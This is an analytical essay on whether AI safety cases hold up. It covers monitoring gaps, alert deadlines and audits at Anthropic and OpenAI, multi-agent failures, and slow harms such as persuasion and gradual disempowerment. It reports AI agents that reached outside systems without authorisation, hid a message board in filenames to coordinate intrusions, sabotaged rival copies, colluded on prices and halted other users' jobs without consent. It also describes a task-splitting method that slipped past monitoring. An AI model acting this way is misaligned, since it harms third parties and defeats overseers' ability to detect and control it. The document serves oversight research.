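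This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues did not inspect the monitoring system themselves. Even so, their finding means that anyone relying on the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. It also makes the low risk rating fragile, because the argument from limited capabilities will weaken as models become more capable, and the conclusion will depend more on monitoring. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

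Anthropic has also disclosed gaps in what its safeguards covered. According to ai.rud.is, it had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage of contractors' conversations when it made its earlier risk assessment. After disclosing the gap, it changed its past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure from the August report, an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

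A company can also miss failures because it doesn't search all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

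Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious.

The January incident went undetected for about seven months, during which a promise to respond within a month of finding a problem would have made no difference. The second search covered 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any team of people to read, so another AI system does most of the reading. A safety case that assumes "someone reads the alerts" therefore needs evidence about how well that system reads them. Anthropic deserves credit for widening the search and publishing the result. The fourth incident came to light partly because the company was preparing for outside scrutiny.

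### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The incident became known by the name of one affected organisation, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by changing its research systems and its monitoring.

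Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the results it wants.) OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that, and many other workloads had to wait until the company could move them to more secure environments.

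The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it extended the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

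Together, these limits allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. If the monitor detected the trouble early, that would be fast enough to interrupt most attacks like the one in AISI's simulated network, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. It would have been too slow for Knight Capital, whose software did its damage in 45 minutes. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the harm, so a developer should justify the limit for each threat in its safety case.

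The limits are also targets, and a record of how often OpenAI meets them would be evidence for the premise. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, so extending it to more activity costs more. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. It also reports that METR has not checked the fixes OpenAI says it made to other flaws.

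On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, which The Indian Express summarises under alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Several of the guidelines concern day-to-day operations:

- AI agents and human reviewers check training data, so that the developer does not reward a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks.
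- Developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Teams repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and any service the model could reach, to find gaps and close them.
- A live monitor looks for misaligned actions and is tuned to catch as many as possible. Urgent alerts go to a person on call, and the system can pause the run automatically before harm occurs.
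- Developers keep transcripts of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them later.

The automatic pause could do most to support the premise. If software stops the run, safety no longer depends on someone reading the alert in time, and engineers can test the software thousands of times. But a monitor tuned to catch nearly everything will also raise many false alarms, each of which might halt an expensive training run. Staff would then have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. A developer that relies on automatic pauses should therefore record every change to the monitor's settings and who approved it.

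The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or customer deployment, although OpenAI's August changes do cover some internal use. A developer could follow every guideline and still have no evidence that anyone would respond to an alert once customers were using the model. Most published sketches are about deployment, so the guidelines would support them only indirectly, by giving some assurance about how the developer trained the model.

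### Evidence that procedures work

Drills can test the whole process of noticing, understanding and responding to a problem. Someone places harmless activity that resembles a real problem in the company's systems, without warning the staff on call, and records how long each step takes them. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised an early version of OpenAI's policy for including "safety drills". But a commitment to hold drills is only another policy, so a safety case should include their results.

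As with penetration tests, a few successful drills prove little. Drills also cannot show that managers would accept the disruption of a real shutdown. OpenAI's two-week pause is better evidence of that because it delayed actual research, but it is a single example and followed a widely reported incident.

Records of how staff handle alerts can provide much larger samples. If staff had met the deadline for each of 3,000 independent alerts, a reviewer could be 95% confident that the true rate of missed deadlines was below about 0.1%. But most alerts are likely to be false alarms, which may be easier to handle than a real emergency at night. The records should therefore include each alert's severity, its arrival time and what staff decided, and drills can test how staff handle rare cases.

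The developer also cannot find gaps in coverage from alert records, because activity that never reached the monitor produced no alert. To estimate c, the developer needs to compare the monitor's logs with an inventory of every place where its models run. Contractors' accounts and test environments built by partners belong in the inventory, because Anthropic's failures occurred in both.

An outside auditor can check whether these records are accurate and complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitored AI agents used internally. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include reporting incidents and verifying that Anthropic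 follows its safety practices.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditors with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

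Some of this criticism is about auditors' lack of power, but an auditor can report that a company ignores its alerts without having the power to stop it. An auditor who depends on the company's goodwill might report less, however. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including the one about weak monitoring, but readers still cannot tell what an auditor chose to leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This matters to the premise because a company that fails to recognise that it has reached a threshold will not start the procedure that the threshold is meant to trigger.

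The terms of access therefore matter. For the October review of misalignment risk, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. For the November review of automated research, METR had much more access. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the many redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would help others speed up. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it applies much less to figures such as the share of alerts that staff handled on time, which a company could usually publish without helping a competitor.

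Employees often know about a lapse long before an auditor does. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches. Robinson said publicly that the companies building AI were not nearly careful enough, and called for a change in culture as well as in rules. His criticism is too general to show which procedures failed, if any. But someone in his position could tell a reviewer a lot about how a report's claims compare with daily practice, and should be able to do so without resigning.

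A developer could give staff a confidential way to report lapses to someone outside management, such as the auditor, and protect those who use it from dismissal and legal threats. It could then publish how many reports it received and how it resolved them. A lack of reports might mean that staff follow the procedures or that they are afraid to speak, so an auditor would also need to interview staff privately, including some who have left.

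## Interactions among many AI systems

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but they may deploy thousands of copies that share files, hand each other work and draw on the same resources. A safety case that applies the test results to such a deployment assumes that systems that are safe alone are also safe together.

Let Hᵢ be the event that system *i* causes harm by itself, and let H* be harm that only several systems together bring about. Then

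P(harm) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) + P(H*).

Tests of single systems provide estimates for the sum but not for P(H*). Those estimates may also be wrong, because an agent can behave differently among other agents than it did alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure among interacting AI agents. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete, as in a market. The paper also lists seven conditions that can lead to such failures: unevenly shared information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback loops, a lack of trust or credible commitments, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and new security weaknesses.

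Their taxonomy lists things for a reviewer to look for but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Experiments from 2026 have begun to provide numbers, mostly from simulations.

### Shared errors across copies

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that copies of a model share flaws in a way that a workforce of independently minded people does not.

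Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails that day, but more than three rarely do. If every copy reacts to the same trigger, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but when one copy fails, all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, and the developer cannot tell which case applies by testing a single copy. Staff who could easily contain three failing copies might be unable to contain 1,000.

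Shared errors also weaken any check that uses the same model. In Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch, a "checker" version of the model debates each research paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If each of five debates had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But five debates are hardly better than one if the model cannot recognise that kind of flaw.

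Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains several examples of copies making the same choice. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that polled the queue 30 times a second. One such program might have done no damage, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

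An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the problem. Nine agents each chose between resource A, which could serve six of them, and resource B, which could serve two. All saw the same record showing that A was working again. In one set of 24 trials, every agent chose A every time, so the group completed six jobs per trial and left B idle. If each agent had picked A at random three times out of four, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs per trial on average. Each agent drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, but the group would have completed more jobs if a few agents had chosen B.

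Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be the same model. The results therefore apply most directly to a developer that runs many copies with similar instructions on its own systems.

### Teams in which nobody checks

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same pattern in AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. All the agents in a team used the same model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

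In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Of these patients, 28 had sepsis, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 patients with sepsis, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated no one else. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

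The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. In a second task, recommending 50 news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

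In the sepsis runs, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams across all models. Transcripts suggest that one reason is that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to about 4 points.

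This is a statistical association and does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended. This could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams' results close to those of single agents in nearly every case, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind in the news task. Appointing a safety lead without the document helped some models much more than others.

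Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not work either. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat in that task but was unreliable in the other. A safety case that cites mutual review among agents would need evidence that the review works for that particular team.

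Discussion can fail even when the group has all the information it needs. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts divided among the agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

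Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks they designed to have no fully satisfactory answer. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, though a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. But a safety case based on single-agent tests uses the same standard, so a large departure from it undermines the case whichever balance is better.

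### Agents that serve different users

Agents that work for different people may have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent, a coordinator, serve everyone. The tests used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from three developers. The table gives results for three of the settings when the separate agents could message each other.

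| Setting and shared resource | Measure | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
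| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar, with medical details arriving over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 70% / 45% | 85% / 60% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some requests concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

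The causes differed between settings. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a developer that measured only the total value would have missed the harm to individual users.

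In the clinic, the agents often had the information but did not act on it. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed when details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the urgent details by the end. Among the assistants, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

The effectiveness of remedies varied just as much. For the assistants, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when rerun without changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although adding a lead had helped considerably in the computing setting. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from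 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a coordinator, but a developer has to test a remedy in its intended setting.

The comparison favours the coordinator because it has every user's request from the start. Also, most of the losses were unfinished work or ignored preferences, which are much less severe than the catastrophes that frontier safety cases usually address.

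Anthropic saw more serious behaviour in some tests where it told each of three copies of a model to convert the same program into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but the most capable models often locked the others out first. The danger came from giving all three instructions at once, since none of them was harmful by itself.

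Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. A developer therefore cannot rule out collusion just by showing that its agents cannot message each other.

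### How safety researchers have handled interactions

In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues leave interactions to the last step and explain that the usual arguments are much easier to apply to a single subsystem. A developer can train one model to attempt a harmful task and see how far it gets, but would struggle to train a thousand models to seize control of a mock AI company together.

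One proposal is for the developer to look for harmful strategies that are easier for a group of AI systems than for one, estimate whether the group could carry them out, and then judge whether it would. For example, many systems might try to escape at the same moment, before staff can respond, or pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone. To test for pooling, the developer could measure how the quality of the systems' research changes as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The developer could also argue that jailbreaks won't spread widely between systems, either because the systems have different vulnerabilities or because staff can quarantine the affected ones. The first argument would be weak for copies of one model.

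In all these examples, many AI systems misbehave. The sepsis teams would probably have passed such an assessment, because their agents were doing the work the manager had assigned and nobody was responsible for the result.

In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues claim that combining the research agent with the oracle adds no risk. They don't develop this claim, but their main calculation depends on it. Sabotage requires many bad actions partly because the checker examines every paper. If the oracle persuaded staff to relax that check, fewer bad actions would be enough, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same. Separate arguments about the agent and the oracle could each be sound and still fail to cover this risk.

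Buhl and colleagues also list a defeater for their claim that runs stay isolated. The agent might interfere with the reset between runs, or separate runs might reach the same plan without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system.

Incidents in 2026 made the concern about isolation more concrete. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated during the Hugging Face incident. They turned filenames in an internal software store into a hidden message board, where they shared ways to break into systems. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. In separate tests by AISI, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs.

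OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models with reduced refusals, so the incident does not show that agents could coordinate unnoticed under normal conditions. The debate sketch's offline datacentre would also be harder to get around. Still, a developer that relies on isolated runs should look for every place where one run could leave something for the next.

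Some safety cases rely on evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal. Anderson also concludes that many copies of such a model could still misbehave together if something in their shared environment, such as a company's code, pushed them into it. He thinks AI companies underestimate this risk, and he recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another model family.

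Google DeepMind's wider safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines structural risks as harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls. It excludes these risks because each may need its own approach, and because many require new norms or institutions that are hard for a developer to create. These are good reasons to exclude a market full of other companies' agents, but poor reasons to exclude a team of agents inside one company, where the developer decides what each agent does and can appoint a safety lead just by changing instructions.

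### Where one developer's evidence ends

Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may run them under agreed rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with no central authority. The further a deployment is from having one organisation in charge, the fewer of the necessary controls the developer can apply itself.

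When one developer controls every agent, its safety case can cover their interactions. The developer can test the actual team, compare it with a single agent, and repeat the tests when it changes the model, the roles or the channels between agents. The developer should also state the largest number of agents the case covers, since the drop in participation between teams of four and sixteen shows that results for a small team may not hold for a larger one. Developers have published little of this evidence. Anderson found hardly any multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The exceptions were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated competition between vending businesses.

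When several organisations share a platform, its operator may have records of their agents' interactions that no participant could collect alone. A developer could rely on those records if the platform's rules gave it access, but it would also depend on the operator to enforce the rules.

Nobody has full evidence of how AI agents will interact on the open internet. A developer cannot test its agents against a competitor's unreleased model or know what instructions other people will give their agents. Even 20 known kinds of agent would form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and an update to any of them could change the results.

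Attackers can exploit this division. Anderson describes a spying campaign in which a hacking group used Claude to break its work into harmless-looking tasks, which it then gave to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop this even though every agent ran on the company's own model. If the group had spread the tasks across several companies' models, each company would have seen only some of them. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people combined two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone.

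A developer can still study how its own agents behave in such encounters by using stand-ins for the agents it cannot test. Anthropic had models choose routes based on reports from four scripted agents, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A safety case could cite such a result as evidence that a model resists deception by other agents, but it would also have to state the assumption that the agents the model meets in use will be no more deceptive than the scripted ones.

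## Harms that build up across society

AI systems can cause harm together even if they never interact. Suppose every accounting firm in a country replaces its trainees with AI. Each firm saves money and each system works as intended, but fifteen years later the country has few experienced accountants who could spot the systems' mistakes. Reviewers of a safety case for any one of the systems would have found nothing wrong.

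A developer that releases a model based on a safety case about catastrophes therefore also relies on the premise that harms which build up without a catastrophic event are either acceptable or someone else's responsibility. None of the published sketches supports this premise, and the way they frame risk makes it easy to miss.

### How the form of a sketch leaves slow harms out

In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity. A slow harm can add up to the same total without any single event that meets this definition. The misuse sketch is even narrower, because its formula starts from the number of deliberate attempts by novices to cause large-scale harm. It therefore counts no harm from a chatbot that shifts the opinions of people who ask it what to think about a tax proposal, however large the shift.

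Sketches also cover a fixed period. Under the 2024 framework, a developer needs a reassessment to extend the deployment window. That works well for a risk that is either present or absent in a given year. But if each reassessment takes the current state of society as its starting point, a loss of 1% a year will look small every time, even though it adds up to almost 10% after ten years.

The test of causation excludes even more. Clymer and colleagues count a developer's AI systems as the cause of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. This makes sense for a cyberattack that relied on one company's model. But suppose that 30 companies sell similar news summaries, and that local newspapers collapse once 20 such products are on the market. If any one company had stayed out, the other 29 would still have caused the collapse. None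 of the 30 would therefore count as the cause under this test, and each could truthfully say so in its safety case.

### Adding up acceptable risks

The cyber template is the only sketch that states a premise about adding up different kinds of risk. Its side-claim for the whole system includes the premise that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable in total. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could support this premise with third-party assessments and standard hazard analyses from engineering.

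The same question comes up lower down, where the template divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. The side-claim there is only that these two categories cover every possible attack, which leaves open whether two acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. In a footnote to an earlier example, which divides cyber risk into separate routes to harm, Goemans and colleagues say they presume that the total is acceptable if each risk is.

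The presumption is hard to check because the template has no numerical threshold. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative one because, they say, nobody can yet evaluate quantitative thresholds reliably, and they did not want to suggest more rigour than they had. That is a fair reason, but it leaves a reviewer unable to add up risks that were each judged acceptable and check whether the total is too high.

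Even a well-supported side-claim would cover only one developer's system. If 30 developers each set a limit of $50 million a year on the expected damage from their model, and each model adds $40 million, then all 30 safety cases are sound, but the models together add $1.2 billion a year.

A regulator trying to keep the total below $1 billion could lower each developer's limit to about $33 million, but all 30 would then fail. The right limit also depends on the number of developers, which none of them controls. With 60 developers, it would be about $17 million.

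Adding up the harm from each product may also give the wrong total. If two chatbots compete for the same person's attention, the second may add little harm. But if the harm comes from people losing every source they trust, the last few products may cause most of it. A developer would need to know about the other products to tell which case applies.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of what a safety case can show about a slow harm, because researchers have measured it carefully for individual models. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a separate test, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a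 fundraising firm at raising real donations.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer could cite results like these in a safety case much as it cites tests of hacking ability.

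These experiments put people into conversations that openly try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation.

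Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

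The effect on a whole population depends on how many people each method reaches. On these figures, open persuasion would have to reach about one person in 21 to move average opinion as much as covert persuasion of everyone. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that one Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts to voters and had just over 35,000 AI conversations as a result. That is about 1.2%. Even if every conversation had moved a voter by 21 points, the average shift per text would have been only a quarter of a point. (The average per voter would be higher if some voters received several texts.)

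So the method that affects each person much less could have the larger total effect. A 1-point shift among 50 million users is 500,000 people. In the experiment, though, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people in both directions. The experiment did not test a chatbot that took the same side with everyone, which would be more worrying.

For open persuasion, a developer could report how persuasive its model is and show that its safeguards make it less so. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. A developer could impose similar limits on political conversations and measure the effect.

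A developer could not say how many voters its model will talk to. Campaigns buy chatbots through vendors, who load them with the candidate's material and may give the campaign full transcripts. The developer may not know which campaigns are using its model, whether the other side is using a rival developer's model, or whether the effects of the two models cancel out.

For covert persuasion, a developer could test whether its model slants its answers without being asked to, and look for signs of this in real conversations. It could also cite the 1-point result, if its model and users were similar enough. But it could not tell from its own records whether competing chatbots slant the same way. If they did, people who switched between them would keep meeting the same argument.

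Eight weeks is also short. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. Nobody knows if covert shifts fade at a similar rate. Suppose covert argument adds 1 point every eight weeks. If 40% of the accumulated shift survives each period, the total levels off at about 1.7 points. If none of it fades, the total reaches 6.5 points in a year. Anyone making a safety case for a one-year deployment would have to say which is closer to the truth.

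Evidence from real elections is reassuring about sudden effects. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the US midterm elections (2026) reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, two Democrats attacked in such advertisements, still won. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that the superhuman persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all.

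This is weaker evidence about slow effects. Experts told CNA that online campaigns could deepen divisions and distrust long after an election, and an election result would not show this. Distrust has many causes, so it would be hard, even with a careful survey, to estimate how much of it AI caused, let alone one company's model.

A developer would also have to decide what counts as harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A 21-point shift could mean that people learned something, so the size of the shift is a poor measure of harm on its own. Accuracy, which a developer can measure for a single model, may be a better one, since a study in *Science* cited by CBS News found that chatbots' claims become less accurate the harder they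 try to persuade.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most far-reaching argument about slow harm. It claims that many separate decisions to let AI do what people used to do could permanently cost humanity control of its future, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but at least as much because these institutions need people. Workers receive around 60% of US national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, who will also have less power to make them do so.

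Competition makes this hard to stop. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting governments to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

They also explain why one institution might not be able to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government for income, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The remedy works only as long as the government keeps serving them.

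Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur while each AI system successfully follows the goals people gave it. The loss of control could then continue even if every safety case were sound, with secure weights, working safeguards and diligent staff.

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, finds the economic part of this unconvincing. He points out that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. Humans would still own the wealth, though possibly very few of them. He also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI systems doing what people want, is about ten times less likely than either an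 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson's objection weakens the claim that everybody would lose control, but it gives much less support to the premise in a safety case. If ordinary competition leaves a small elite with nearly all economic and political power, most people have suffered a grave harm, and a case about catastrophic misuse or scheming would not have covered that either.

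He also argues that society can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, with better understanding than anyone has today and with help from AI. Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, resistance and open conflict. People have reversed many trends in the past.

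This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of steady decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but mostly answer that economic power could shape politics and culture in AI's favour, which is possible but unproven. The premise that society will respond in time also needs evidence. Jedlička expects the response itself to be disruptive, so this safeguard might cause some harm of its own.

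A timely response also requires someone to measure the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much popular content people still create, and how complex legislation has become. A national statistics office could collect some of these figures. A developer could supply data about its own customers but could not work out the totals.

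### Whether a safety case should cover these harms

Some researchers think it is a misuse of the word "safe" to apply it to a system whose safety case ignores slow harms. Engineers in older fields define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and Feakins and colleagues note that the definition has come to cover some psychological harm as well as physical and environmental harm. They add that misaligned AI could do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe. They also ask who decides which hazards safety cases must address if a regulator will evaluate them.

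*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes including large-scale societal risks alongside single catastrophic events. It says that a focus on capabilities leaves out harms such as the decline of democratic norms and widespread discrimination. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that restricting the field to catastrophes would exclude experts on other harms from political debate, and so make the field worse at reducing harm. An official who reads that a model is safe may assume that somebody has considered its effects on employment or public trust.

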